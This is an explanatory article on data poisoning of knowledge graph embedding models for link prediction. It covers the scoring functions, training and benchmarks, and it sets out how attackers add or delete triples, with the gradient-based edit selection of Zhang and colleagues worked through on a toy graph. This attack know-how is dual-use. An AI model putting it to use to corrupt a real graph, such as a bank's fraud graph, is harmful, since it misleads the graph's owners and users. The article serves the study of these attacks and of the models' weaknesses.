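# Data poisoning of knowledge graph embedding models for link prediction

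## How does a knowledge graph embedding model predict a missing link?

A knowledge graph stores facts as a network. Its nodes are things (people, cities, proteins, bank accounts), and each labelled arrow from one node to another represents one fact. A knowledge graph embedding (KGE) model learns a vector, or list of numbers, for every node and every kind of arrow, and uses the vectors to guess which arrows are missing. In a data poisoning attack, someone adds, deletes or alters a few of the stored facts without touching the model itself, then waits for the model's owner to retrain it on the changed graph. These attacks exploit how the models normally work, and researchers have studied them since about 2019.

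A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple, (subject, relation, object), such as (Athens, is located in, Greece). The subject and object are entities, and the relation is the type of link between them. Real graphs are large. Freebase, a database of general facts, held around 1.2 billion triples on more than 80 million entities when *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, 2013) drew test data from it. Real graphs are also missing many facts, because volunteers and automatic extraction from web pages record only what they come across. According to figures from 2014 and 2015 cited in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues, 2017), more than 66% of the people in Freebase and in DBpedia, a similar database, had no birthplace on record.

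Link prediction is the task of ranking all entities as possible answers to a triple whose subject or object is missing. This is feasible because the known facts in a graph provide evidence about the missing ones. For example, a person's country of birth follows from their city of birth. Other inferences are less certain. *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction* (Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a man born in Athens, who is probably but not certainly Greek. One could write logical rules for these inferences or have a program search for them. A KGE model uses no explicit rules and instead encodes the regularities it finds in its vectors.

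### From three vectors to one score

Every KGE model has a scoring function $f(s, r, o)$, which takes the vectors $e_s$, $e_r$ and $e_o$ of the subject, relation and object and returns a number. A higher number means a more plausible triple. The models differ mainly in their scoring functions.

TransE, the model of Bordes and colleagues, uses the relation as a displacement. Start at the subject, move by the relation vector, and you should land near the object:

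$$f(s,r,o) = -\lVert e_s + e_r - e_o \rVert$$

The double bars denote the length of a vector, so the score is minus the distance between where the move ends and its target. A move that ends exactly on the target scores 0, and all others score below 0.

DistMult, which Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014), in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, introduced, multiplies instead of adding. With $k$ numbers in each vector,

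$$f(s,r,o) = \langle e_s, e_r, e_o\rangle = \sum_{j=1}^{k} e_{s,j}\, e_{r,j}\, e_{o,j}$$

The model multiplies the first coordinates of the subject, relation and object vectors together, does the same for each remaining coordinate, and adds up the products. The relation vector weights the product of the subject and object values at each coordinate.

A toy graph with two coordinates per vector makes this concrete, and later sections return to it. Ana has the vector (1, 2), Ben (2, 1), Cara (1, 1), Dan (1, 0) and Eve (0, 1). The relation $r$ has the vector (1, 1), and a second relation $q$ has (2, 1). The triple (Ana, $r$, Ben) then scores 1·1·2 + 2·1·1 = 4. The rest of Ana's row looks like this:

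| Candidate object | Vector | Score of (Ana, $r$, candidate) | Score of (Ana, $q$, candidate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | (2, 1) | 4 | 6 |
| Cara | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 |
| Eve | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Dan | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |

For the query (Ana, $r$, ?), the model ranks Ben first and Cara second. Ana herself would score 5, because DistMult scores an entity paired with itself highly when the relation vector is positive. The toy graph rules out links from an entity to itself, but the standard benchmarks do not. Some models pass the score through the logistic function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ to get something like a probability, which turns 4 into 0.98 and 3 into 0.95. This does not change the order of the candidates, which is all that link prediction uses.

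DistMult gives a triple and its reverse the same score, because the order of factors in a product makes no difference. (Ben, $r$, Ana) therefore also scores 4, and in general $f(s,r,o) = f(o,r,s)$ for every relation and every pair. This is right for "is a sibling of" but clearly wrong for "is older than". The flaw does less harm than one might expect, because link prediction compares candidate answers, such as Ben and Cara, and never compares a triple with its own reverse. It does cause errors when a relation forms chains. For example, if the graph records that a poodle is a kind of dog, "poodle" will also score high as an answer to what a dog is a kind of. *Knowledge Base Completion* (Kadlec, Bajgar and Kleindienst, 2017) calls the assumption of symmetry "clearly unrealistic" and also reports that two other groups had got better results from the unchanged DistMult formula, one with new training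 settings and a new loss function, the other with new settings alone.

ComplEx, the model of Trouillon and colleagues from 2016, repairs the flaw by letting the vectors contain complex numbers. A complex number $a + bi$ has a real part $a$ and an imaginary part $b$, with $i^2 = -1$, and its conjugate is $a - bi$. ComplEx takes the DistMult product, but with the conjugate of the object vector, and keeps the real part of the result:

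$$f(s,r,o) = \mathrm{Re}\,\langle e_s, e_r, \bar{e}_o\rangle$$

Multiplied out, this is a sum of four ordinary DistMult-style products:

$$\langle \mathrm{Re}\,e_r, \mathrm{Re}\,e_s, \mathrm{Re}\,e_o\rangle + \langle \mathrm{Re}\,e_r, \mathrm{Im}\,e_s, \mathrm{Im}\,e_o\rangle + \langle \mathrm{Im}\,e_r, \mathrm{Re}\,e_s, \mathrm{Im}\,e_o\rangle - \langle \mathrm{Im}\,e_r, \mathrm{Im}\,e_s, \mathrm{Re}\,e_o\rangle$$

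Swapping the subject and object leaves the first two terms unchanged but reverses the sign of the sum of the last two. Both of those terms contain the imaginary part of the relation vector, so a relation with no imaginary part is symmetric, as in DistMult, while a purely imaginary relation gives the reversed triple the opposite score. Training can place each relation anywhere between these two extremes. For example, with a single coordinate, if the subject is 1 and both the object and the relation are $i$, the score is the real part of $1 \cdot i \cdot (-i)$, which is 1. The reversed triple's score is the real part of $i \cdot i \cdot 1$, which is −1.

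TransE has the opposite problem: it struggles with symmetric relations. To score both (s, r, o) and (o, r, s) perfectly, it needs $e_s + e_r = e_o$ and $e_o + e_r = e_s$, which together imply $e_r = 0$. Trouillon, Gaussier and colleagues (2017), in *On Inductive Abilities of Latent Factor Models for Relational Learning*, point out that the two directions also get equal scores when the relation vector is perpendicular to the difference between the entity vectors. But with Euclidean distance, the squared error in both directions is then $\lVert e_o - e_s\rVert^2 + \lVert e_r\rVert^2$, so the scores are good only if the relation vector is close to zero and the two entities lie close together. TransE can therefore fit a symmetric relation only by reducing it to closeness between entities, and two different symmetric relations whose vectors are both near zero become hard to tell apart.

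The fourth model that recurs in the attack literature is ConvE, from Dettmers and colleagues. It reshapes the subject and relation vectors into small grids, stacks them, applies a layer of convolution filters and a projection, and multiplies the result with the object vector. Researchers usually classify TransE as an additive model and DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE as multiplicative models. Some poisoning attacks work on only one of these two families.

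### Training against made-up falsehoods

The vectors start out random. Training has to raise the scores of true triples above those of false ones, but the benchmark graphs contain no false triples. Training therefore creates them by replacing the subject or object of a training triple with another entity and treating the result as false. For example, (Ana, $r$, Ben) might become (Ana, $r$, Dan) or (Eve, $r$, Ben). This process is called negative sampling, and the resulting triples are called negative triples.

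Bordes and colleagues trained TransE by comparing each true triple with a negative one. Write $d$ for the distance by which a triple misses and $\gamma$ for a fixed margin. The loss for the pair is

$$\big[\gamma + d(s,r,o) - d(s',r,o')\big]_+$$

where $(s', r, o')$ differs from the true triple in one entity only, and the bracket counts as zero when its content is negative. The loss vanishes once the negative triple misses by at least $\gamma$ more than the true one. Bordes and colleagues also rescale every entity vector to length 1 at each step, since training could otherwise shrink the loss just by making the vectors longer.

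ComplEx and many later models use a logistic loss, $\log(1 + \exp(-Y f(s,r,o)))$, with $Y = 1$ for a true triple and $Y = -1$ for a negative one. In the toy graph, a training step on (Ana, $r$, Ben) adds to Ana's vector a small multiple of (2, 1), the coordinate-by-coordinate product of $r$ and Ben. A step on the negative triple (Ana, $r$, Dan) subtracts a small multiple of (1, 0). Every training triple that mentions Ana changes the same vector, so what the model learns from one fact affects its predictions about others. A false triple planted in the training data affects those predictions in the same way.

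The number of negatives affects accuracy. On FB15k, one of the benchmark graphs below, Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues gained up to 0.08 on their main accuracy measure by going from one negative per true triple to ten. Dettmers and colleagues went further and scored each subject-relation pair against all entities at once, which made evaluation on FB15k over 300 times faster. They labelled recorded triples 1 and everything else 0, so the 0 labels include the missing true facts that the model is later supposed to find. The model can still find them because the shared vectors leave it too little room to memorise every label, so it learns the regularities in the graph instead.

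### How to mark the answers

To test a model, researchers hold back some true triples from training. For each one, they replace the object with every entity in turn, sort the resulting triples by score, and note the rank of the correct entity. They then do the same with the subject, so each test triple yields two ranks.

A question can have several right answers. Suppose, for this calculation only, that the test set consists of (Ana, $r$, Ben) and (Ana, $r$, Eve). When the model is tested on the second triple, Ben and Cara both score higher than Eve, so she ranks third. But Ben is also a correct answer, so ranking him above Eve is not a mistake. Bordes and colleagues therefore proposed removing from the ranking every other triple that appears in the training, validation or test data. In this filtered ranking, Eve comes second, behind Cara. Nearly all later work reports filtered ranks.

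Two summary figures are standard. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1 divided by the rank. Hits@k is the share of test questions whose correct entity comes in the top k. For the two toy triples the filtered object ranks are 1 for Ben and 2 for Eve. Ana is the best-scoring subject both times, which adds two more ranks of 1. So

$$\mathrm{MRR} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + 1 + 1\right) = 0.875$$

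while Hits@1 is 3 out of 4, or 75%, and Hits@3 is 100%. Without the filter Eve's rank would be 3 and the MRR about 0.833.

MRR is most sensitive to changes near the top of the ranking. When the correct answer falls from rank 1 to rank 2, the question's score drops by 0.5, while a fall from rank 10 to rank 100 lowers it by only 0.09. An attacker can therefore halve a question's contribution by pushing a single false answer above a correct one that was ranked first, so a large drop in MRR in an attack study may reflect only small changes in rank.

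Tied scores are a smaller problem. In the toy graph, (Ana, $r$, Cara) and (Ben, $r$, Cara) both score 3, so Ana's rank as a subject depends on how the program breaks the tie. *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (2019) compares published models' results when the correct triple is placed first, last or at random among triples with the same score. On WN18RR, another of the benchmark graphs, the choice makes no difference to ConvE, whose MRR is 0.444 under all three rules.

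### The benchmark graphs

Most of the evidence on poisoning comes from two graphs, FB15k-237 and WN18RR, which are repaired versions of FB15k and WN18, two graphs that Bordes and colleagues built. FB15k is an extract from Freebase, with many facts about films, actors, awards and sports teams. WN18 comes from WordNet, a dictionary database whose entities are word senses and whose relations include "is a more general term for" (hypernym) and "is a part of".

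| Graph | Entities | Relations | Training / validation / test triples | Triples per entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k | 14,951 | 1,345 | 483,142 / 50,000 / 59,071 | 39.6 |
| FB15k-237 | 14,541 | 237 | 272,115 / 17,535 / 20,466 | 21.3 |
| WN18 | 40,943 | 18 | 141,442 / 5,000 / 5,000 | 3.7 |
| WN18RR | 40,943 | 11 | 86,835 / 3,034 / 3,134 | 2.3 |

The original benchmarks, FB15k and WN18, leaked test facts into their training data. WordNet records each hierarchy in both directions, so for a test triple (s, hyponym, o) the training data often contained (o, hypernym, s), the same fact reversed. Bordes and colleagues had already dropped Freebase relations whose labels marked them as reversals, but many unmarked ones remained. *Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference* (Toutanova and Chen, 2015) found that a simple model built on directly observable features did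 surprisingly well on both datasets, and introduced FB15k-237, a subset of FB15k without inverse relations. Dettmers and colleagues then showed that a simple rule that looks for the reversed triple matched the best published results on FB15k and WN18. In response, they made WN18RR and advised against using the two original datasets. *A Novel Embedding Model for Knowledge Base Completion* (2017) is one of the papers that adopted FB15k-237 and WN18RR for this reason.

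The repair removed inverse pairs of relations but kept symmetric ones. WN18RR still contains "derivationally related form", which holds in both directions, and an attacker can exploit such relations.

Results on the old graphs still show the strengths and limits of the scoring functions. On WN18, Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues report the MRR for each relation separately. For the symmetric relation "similar to", DistMult and ComplEx both reach 1.000 and TransE only 0.244. For "hypernym", which runs one way, ComplEx has 0.953, DistMult 0.791 and TransE 0.446. The algebra predicts the results for "similar to" and the gap between ComplEx and DistMult for "hypernym". It does not explain why TransE does so badly on a hierarchy, which is what it was designed to model. Part of the reason is that TransE often ranks the correct entity near the top but seldom first. Over the whole of WN18, it had the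 correct entity in the top ten 93% of the time and in first place 9% of the time.

On the repaired graphs the scores are far lower. The figures that matter most here are those of Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods*, who trained all four models as victims for their attacks. Before any poisoning they measured:

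| Graph and measure | TransE | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, MRR | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| WN18RR, Hits@1 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| FB15k-237, MRR | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| FB15k-237, Hits@1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

A clean model ranks the correct entity first in fewer than half of the test questions, and in about a quarter on FB15k-237. The study attacks only triples that the victim model ranks first. TransE had 15 such triples in the entire WN18RR test set, while each of the other three models had more than a thousand, so any percentage for TransE on WN18RR is based on those 15 triples.

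*When Confidence Turns Against You* (Memariani, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) includes both graphs among its five test graphs and reports 21.33 triples per entity for FB15k-237 and 2.27 for WN18RR, counting held-out triples. Each triple involves two entities, so the average entity takes part in about 43 triples in FB15k-237 and between four and five in WN18RR. An entity's vector in WN18RR is therefore learned from only a handful of facts, which is the main reason sparse graphs are easier to poison.

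## What can the attacker change, and what counts as success?

In data poisoning, the attacker influences a model only by changing its training data. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, distinguish this from evasion, in which the attacker leaves the training data unchanged and gives a trained model a misleading input, such as a subtly altered photograph. This distinction is standard in computer security, and a taxonomy summarised by the OECD also lists evasion and poisoning as separate threats to predictive AI.

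Evasion makes little sense against link prediction. At test time, a KGE model receives a query such as (Ana, $r$, ?), which consists of two names from a fixed list. A photograph of a stop sign can change slightly and still show a stop sign, but replacing Ana with Eve makes a different query. To change the answer to the same query, the attacker has to change what the model learns. Open graphs make this possible. Zhang and colleagues point out that Freebase took in contributions from its users, and Memariani and colleagues imagine an attacker who slips false edits into a routine update.

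### One optimisation inside another

Suppose the attacker wants the model to stop predicting (Ana, $r$, Ben), a true fact that is missing from the training graph. Write $G$ for the training graph, $\Delta$ for a set of edits, $G \oplus \Delta$ for the edited graph and $\theta$ for all the vectors in the model. With a budget of $M$ edits, the attacker's problem is

$$\min_{|\Delta| \le M} f_{\hat\theta(\Delta)}(s, r, o) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat\theta(\Delta) = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}(G \oplus \Delta;\, \theta)$$

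In the right-hand part, the owner finds the vectors that minimise the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the edited graph. In the left-hand part, the attacker chooses the set of at most $M$ edits that makes those vectors give the target triple the lowest score. To promote a false triple instead, the attacker replaces the outer minimum with a maximum.

Researchers call this bilevel optimisation and also use it outside graphs. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) applies it to logistic regression and cites a 2015 version by Mei and Zhu, in which the attacker chooses a target model and looks for the smallest change to the training data that will produce it. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) assumes that the owner, unaware of the attack, trains on every data point, including the poisoned ones. The formula above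 depends on the same assumption.

Exact search is infeasible because the attacker has to solve the inner problem for every candidate edit, by training a new model on the edited graph. Each training run takes time at least proportional to the size of the graph. Deletions have far fewer candidates than additions. Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns*, put the maximum for a target triple in FB15k-237 in the thousands. For an addition, the attacker keeps one of the target's entities and can combine it with any relation and any other entity, which gives 14,541 × 237, or about 3.4 million, candidates in FB15k-237. If each retraining took one minute, trying them all would take more than six years for one target and one edit. With two edits, there are about six trillion pairs to try.

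Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2019), in *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications*, carried out the exact test on two tiny graphs, Nations with 14 entities and Kinship with 104. For ten random targets, they removed each neighbouring triple in turn, retrained the model and recorded how much the target's score changed. For additions, they tried only 200 random candidates per target, even on these graphs. They used the results to check a faster estimate, since every attack on a graph of realistic size has to estimate the effect of retraining without doing it.

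The graph attacks usually also simplify the problem by having the attacker pick the edits for each target separately, using the clean model, and then make them all together. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks* describes how an attacker in regression can instead place poisoned points one at a time, choosing each based on the earlier ones.

### The attacker's options

An attacker can add, delete or alter triples. Zhang and colleagues study additions and deletions, as do Pezeshkpour and colleagues. Memariani and colleagues alter triples by replacing the subject, relation or object with a random alternative from the same graph. An alteration deletes one triple and adds another, so the number of triples stays the same. None of these changes requires inventing new entities, which Memariani and colleagues explicitly forbid. Which changes are realistic depends on the graph. For example, a public database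 may accept new facts from anyone but protect existing ones.

Most attacks make their edits in the target's neighbourhood, the triples that share its subject or object. Zhang and colleagues try to change entity vectors rather than relation vectors because a relation's vector depends on far more facts than an entity's does (in FB15k-237, more than 1,100 training triples per relation), so a few edits barely shift it. Definitions of the neighbourhood vary. Pezeshkpour and colleagues allow only edits to triples that share the target's object, while Bhardwaj and colleagues, in their study of instance attribution, allow edits to triples that share either entity. To make the comparison fair, they re-ran the earlier attacks under their own rule.

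A suspicious owner would look first for edits next to the target. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed indirect attacks, which change facts about a neighbour of the target's entity and rely on training to pass the effect along. To catch these, an owner has to check every entity within several steps of the target, and the number of entities to check grows exponentially with the number of steps. But indirect attacks are weaker. On WN18, one direct deletion per target lowered TransE's MRR from 0.39 to 0.11, whereas five indirect deletions per target lowered it only to 0.35.

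Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and learned vectors, but can influence the model only through the training data. Both studies by Bhardwaj and colleagues assume this access. Few real attackers would have it, but assuming it shows how much damage poisoning could do. A score-query attacker can submit triples and see the model's scores, as a customer of an online prediction service might. Memariani and colleagues study this case, using a model they trained themselves to simulate the service. A strict black-box attacker has only the graph, perhaps with text descriptions of its entities. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMAtKGE*, give such a graph to a large language model and ask it to pick the edit. Even this attacker needs to read the training data, which few people can do when the graph belongs to a bank or a hospital.

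The last choice is between targeted and untargeted attacks. In an untargeted attack no single prediction matters, and the attacker wants the model to get worse overall. Memariani and colleagues measure success by the relative drop in a test metric $m$, such as MRR, after the attacker has perturbed a set $B$ of training triples:

$$\frac{m(\hat\theta_{\text{clean}}) - m(\hat\theta_B)}{m(\hat\theta_{\text{clean}})} \ge \rho$$

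With a threshold $\rho$ of 5%, a fall in MRR from 0.40 to 0.38 would just count as success. Such attacks need far larger budgets than targeted ones. Memariani and colleagues alter 2%, 4% or 6% of the training triples. In FB15k-237, 2% is more than 5,400 triples, compared with one to a few dozen edits per target in the targeted studies.

### Pushing a true answer down or a false one up

Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate their attacks with fraud detection. A model trained on a graph of people and bank accounts predicts that Karl is affiliated with Joe the mobster, and an attacker adds triples that connect Karl to the unsuspicious Bob instead. This attacker only needs to stop the model from making a true prediction. A seller who wants a recommendation system to favour their product has a harder task, because they need the model to rank one particular false link first.

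In the formula, degrading a true answer and promoting a false one differ by a sign, so Zhang and colleagues treat degrading as the general case. In a ranking, promoting a false answer to the top always displaces the true one, but an attacker can displace the true answer without putting the chosen false one first. Take the query (Ana, $r$, ?) from the toy graph, where Ben scores 4, Cara 3, Eve 2 and Dan 1. Suppose the edits move Ben's vector from (2, 1) to (0.5, 1). His score falls to 2.5 and Cara overtakes him, so the query's reciprocal rank drops from 1 to 0.5. This succeeds as a degrading attack, but it fails if the attacker wanted the model to answer "Dan", who is still last. To put Dan first, the edits would have to change his own vector. Moving it from (1, 0) to (1, 2), for example, would raise his score to 5, and Ben would drop to second place with his original score of 4.

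Most published evidence concerns attacks that degrade a model's predictions. *RAG Safety* (2025), a paper on poisoning the knowledge graphs that language models consult, describes most earlier attacks as attempts to worsen link prediction for specific targets, and in 2025 Li and colleagues were still measuring how far true facts fell in a model's predictions. These results show that an attacker can make a model miss true facts, but not that an attacker can make it assert a chosen falsehood, for which there is less evidence.

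Lowering the target's score also doesn't always lower its rank. If the edits halve Ana's vector to (0.5, 1), all four candidates lose half their score and the order stays the same, so the prediction doesn't change. This is one reason to raise a competitor's score as well. In the study of inference patterns, Bhardwaj and colleagues choose a decoy triple such as (Ana, $r$, Cara) and look for edits that raise it above the target.

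Under filtered ranking, adding the decoy itself to the training graph doesn't help the attacker. Suppose the attacker adds (Ana, $r$, Cara), and the retrained model gives Cara a score of 6 and Ben a score of 4. Cara is now a recorded answer, so the filter drops her from the comparison and Ben still ranks first. The attacker has to raise the decoy's score while keeping the decoy out of the graph. Adding (Cara, $r$, Ana) would do this against DistMult, whose scores are symmetric. The restriction comes from how researchers evaluate predictions, not from any limit on real attackers, although a false fact added directly to the graph is also easier for the graph's owner to find.

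### The standard experiment

A typical experiment starts with a model trained on the clean graph. The researchers pick target triples from the test set, usually ones that this model ranks high, because lowering an answer that already ranks 5,000th would make little difference. They compute the edits for each target, discard duplicates and additions that the graph already contains, and apply the rest all at once. They then train a new model on the edited graph with the same settings and compare the targets' ranks before and after.

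The details vary more than this outline suggests:

| Study | Edits | Access | Budget | Target triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | add or delete | white-box | 1 to 60 per target | 100 random test triples |
| Pezeshkpour and colleagues | add or delete | white-box | 1 per target | all test triples, or 100 narrow wins |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues, inference patterns | add | white-box | 1 or 2 per decoy, 2 decoys per target | all ranked in the top ten |
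| Bhardwaj and colleagues, instance attribution | add or delete | white-box | 1 per target | 100 of those ranked first |
| Li and colleagues | add or delete | black-box | 1 per target | those that all four models rank first |
| Memariani and colleagues | alter | score queries, simulated | 2%, 4% or 6% of the graph | none (untargeted) |

The measured effect of an attack can differ several-fold depending on which triples it targets. Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran their strongest attack against DistMult on YAGO3-10, a graph with about a million training triples, using two sets of targets. When they targeted the whole test set, Hits@1 fell by 10.1 percentage points, from 37% to 26.9%. When they targeted only 100 triples that the model ranked first by the narrowest margins, Hits@1 fell by 50.7 points, from 100% to 49.3%.

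Part of any such fall has nothing to do with the skill of the attack, which is why these studies include a random baseline: the same number of edits, chosen at random, followed by the same retraining. For deletions against DistMult, Bhardwaj and colleagues report the following MRRs in the attribution study, where every target starts at rank 1 and the MRR therefore at 1.00:

| Deletion, one per target | WN18RR | FB15k-237 |
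|---|---|---|
| Random, anywhere in the graph | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Random, beside the target | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Best deliberate attack | 0.25 | 0.56 |

On FB15k-237, a hundred random deletions remove about one training triple in 2,700, and hardly any of them would concern the targets, yet the MRR falls by a third. The lost facts can hardly explain this drop, and the retraining itself is a likelier cause. Training starts from random vectors, so a second run ranks some answers differently. The researchers selected triples that the first run ranked at the top, so those triples can only stay there or fall. The results of Zhang and colleagues fit this explanation. They drew their targets at random, whatever their rank, and some of their random edits appeared to help. For example, TransE's MRR on WN18 rose from 0.39 to 0.44 after random indirect deletions.

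The damage attributable to an attack is therefore the gap between the effects of deliberate and random edits. On WN18RR this gap is large, with an MRR of 0.25 after deliberate edits and 0.87 after random deletions beside the target. On FB15k-237 the best attack seems to cut the MRR by 44%, but random deletions beside the target cause all but 0.10 of that drop. For additions the gap can disappear. When Li and colleagues added one triple per target to FB15k-237, DistMult's MRR was between 0.64 and 0.67 with five deliberate methods and 0.66 with random additions.

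## How can gradients show which triple to add or delete?

Retraining the model for every candidate edit would take years, so an attacker needs a quick way to estimate the result of retraining. One can start with the gradient of the target triple's score, which gives the rate at which the score rises as each number in a vector grows. Anyone with white-box access can compute it from the clean model almost instantly. Two groups published gradient-based attacks in 2019, and each described its work as the first of its kind. Zhang and colleagues first decide where an entity's vector should move, then look for edits that would push it that way. Pezeshkpour and colleagues start from a single edit and estimate where retraining would leave the vector.

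### Pick a direction, then find the edits

Take the target (Ana, $r$, Ben) from the toy graph, which scores 4 under DistMult. Zhang and colleagues shift the vector of one entity in the target, here Ana. The score falls fastest when her vector moves against the gradient, so with a step size $\alpha$ the ideal shift is

$$\epsilon^* = -\alpha\,\frac{\partial f(s,r,o)}{\partial e_s}$$

For DistMult, the gradient of the score with respect to the subject vector is the elementwise product of the relation and object vectors, which is (2, 1) for $r$ and Ben. With a step size of 0.5, moving against the gradient would shift Ana by (−1, −0.5), from (1, 2) to (0, 1.5). The target's score would drop from 4 to 1.5.

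The attacker now has to find edits that make training produce something like this new vector. For deletions, the candidates are the training triples that have Ana as their subject. Each one, $(s, r_i, o_i)$, gets a benefit score:

$$\eta^-(s,r_i,o_i) = f(e_s, r_i, o_i) - \lambda_1 f(e_s+\epsilon^*, r_i, o_i)$$

The first term is the fact's current plausibility. Zhang and colleagues reason that training pushes up the scores of recorded facts, so a fact with a high score has probably strongly influenced Ana's vector. The second term is the fact's plausibility after the shift. A fact that would still fit well supports the shift, so the attacker should keep it. The weight $\lambda_1$ sets the balance between the two terms.

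Suppose Ana's only facts in the training graph are (Ana, $q$, Dan) and (Ana, $q$, Eve), which both score 2. After the shift, Dan's fact would score 0 and Eve's 1.5. With $\lambda_1 = 1$, deleting Dan's fact has a benefit of 2 and deleting Eve's a benefit of 0.5, so an attacker who can delete only one fact deletes Dan's.

For additions the terms change places:

$$\eta^+(s,r_j,o_j) = \lambda_2 f(e_s+\epsilon^*, r_j, o_j) - \lambda_3 f(e_s, r_j, o_j)$$

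A good triple to add looks implausible now but would fit the shifted vector. No existing entity in the toy graph provides one. Their coordinates are all zero or positive, so Ana's facts about them would all lose score when her coordinates shrink. Trained vectors also contain negative numbers. If the graph had an entity Finn with the vector (−1, 1), then (Ana, $q$, Finn) would score 0 now and 1.5 after the shift. With both weights at 1, the benefit of adding it would be 1.5.

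The attacker then ranks all candidates by benefit and applies the top $M$. On a laptop with 4 GB of memory, this took Zhang and colleagues an average of 0.13 seconds per target for deletions and 3.36 seconds for additions. They kept additions that fast by scoring only a sample of the possible relation-object pairs, which number about 20 million in FB15k.

With DistMult and $\lambda_1 = 1$, the deletion formula simplifies. The two terms differ only by the effect of the shift, which leaves

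$$\eta^- = \alpha\,\langle\, e_r \circ e_o,\; e_{r_i}\circ e_{o_i}\,\rangle$$

where $\circ$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. In the example this is 0.5 times the dot product of (2, 1) with (2, 0) for Dan's fact, or with (0, 1) for Eve's. The attack thus deletes the fact that pulls Ana's vector most strongly in the direction that supports the target. The plausibility of the fact no longer matters in itself, although it was half of the original reasoning. It matters again if $\lambda_1$ is below 1, but the paper gives neither the weights nor the step size behind its results.

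The benefit score is also only a rough estimate of an edit's effect after retraining. It doesn't account for how strongly Ana's remaining facts constrain her vector. It is computed for each edit separately, so two edits in the top $M$ may have much the same effect.

### One hundred random targets

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 100 randomly chosen test triples from FB15k and 100 from WN18. Their victims were TransE and two other models. TransR maps both entities into a space specific to the relation before it applies the translation. RESCAL is a multiplicative model that gives each relation a full matrix of weights, of which DistMult keeps only the diagonal. The budget for deletions was four per target on FB15k and one on WN18, and for additions eight and six. The table shows the targets' MRR before the attack and after retraining:

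| Graph and model | Clean | Random deletions | Chosen deletions | Random additions | Chosen additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k, TransE | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| FB15k, TransR | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| FB15k, RESCAL | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| WN18, TransE | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| WN18, TransR | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| WN18, RESCAL | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

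Deletion on WN18 is by far the most effective attack. Deleting one chosen triple per target leaves TransE's MRR at 0.11, compared with 0.36 for a random one. For RESCAL, the share of targets with the correct entity in the top ten falls from 72% to 5%. On FB15k, four chosen deletions per target lower the MRR by only 0.06 or 0.07, while random deletions have no effect.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the graphs to density, and a rough calculation supports them. The average WN18 entity is the subject of 3.5 training triples, so one deletion removes more than a quarter of them. In FB15k the average is 32, so four deletions remove an eighth. Six new facts would nearly triple what WN18 records about an average subject, and anyone who looked at that entity would probably notice. Zhang and colleagues call their budgets low enough to go unnoticed, which is more plausible for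 the graph as a whole, since 600 additions are only 0.4% of WN18's training triples.

On FB15k, there is little evidence that choosing the additions helps. Eight additions per target lower TransE's MRR to 0.24, whether they are chosen or random. Hits@10 is slightly lower with chosen additions, at 42% compared with 46% for random ones. For TransR and RESCAL, chosen additions lower MRR by 0.02 and 0.03 more than random ones do. The study reports one figure for each setting and doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs, so gaps this small could be chance. Raising the budget is unlikely to change these results much, since the damage levelled off when Zhang and colleagues added more edits against TransE on WN18.

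### Going through a neighbour

In an indirect attack on Ana, the edits concern a neighbour, say Dan. The attacker still wants to shift Ana by $\epsilon^*$ and now also needs a shift for Dan that would draw her that way. With $e_1$ for Dan's vector and $r_1$ for the relation that links him to Ana, Zhang and colleagues define it as

$$\epsilon_1^* = \arg\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert=\alpha}\; f(e_s+\epsilon^*, r_1, e_1+\epsilon) - f(e_s, r_1, e_1+\epsilon)$$

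This shift makes the score of the fact linking Ana and Dan at her vector's new position as high as possible relative to its score at the old one. For DistMult, the best shift points in the direction of $\epsilon^* \circ r_1$. Here the linking relation is $q$, so the direction is (−1, −0.5) times (2, 1), or (−2, −0.5), and scaling it to length 0.5 gives about (−0.49, −0.12). Dan would move from (1, 0) to (0.51, −0.12). During training, the fact (Ana, $q$, Dan) currently pulls Ana's vector along (2, 0). After the shift it would pull along (1.03, −0.12), supporting the target about half as much.

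The attacker now treats Dan as the entity to move and scores edits to his other facts with the same benefit formulas. For a longer path, the attacker repeats the calculation, using each entity's shift to determine the next entity's shift.

Only part of the push reaches Ana, as a simplified version of TransE shows. If the model minimised squared distances and ignored negative triples, Ana's vector would settle at the average of the positions implied by her individual facts. With $n$ facts, shifting one of those positions moves the average by only $1/n$ as much. The average entity takes part in about 65 training triples in FB15k and about 7 in WN18, so a neighbour's shift reaches Ana at roughly 1/65 or 1/7 of its strength, and each further step along a path divides it again.

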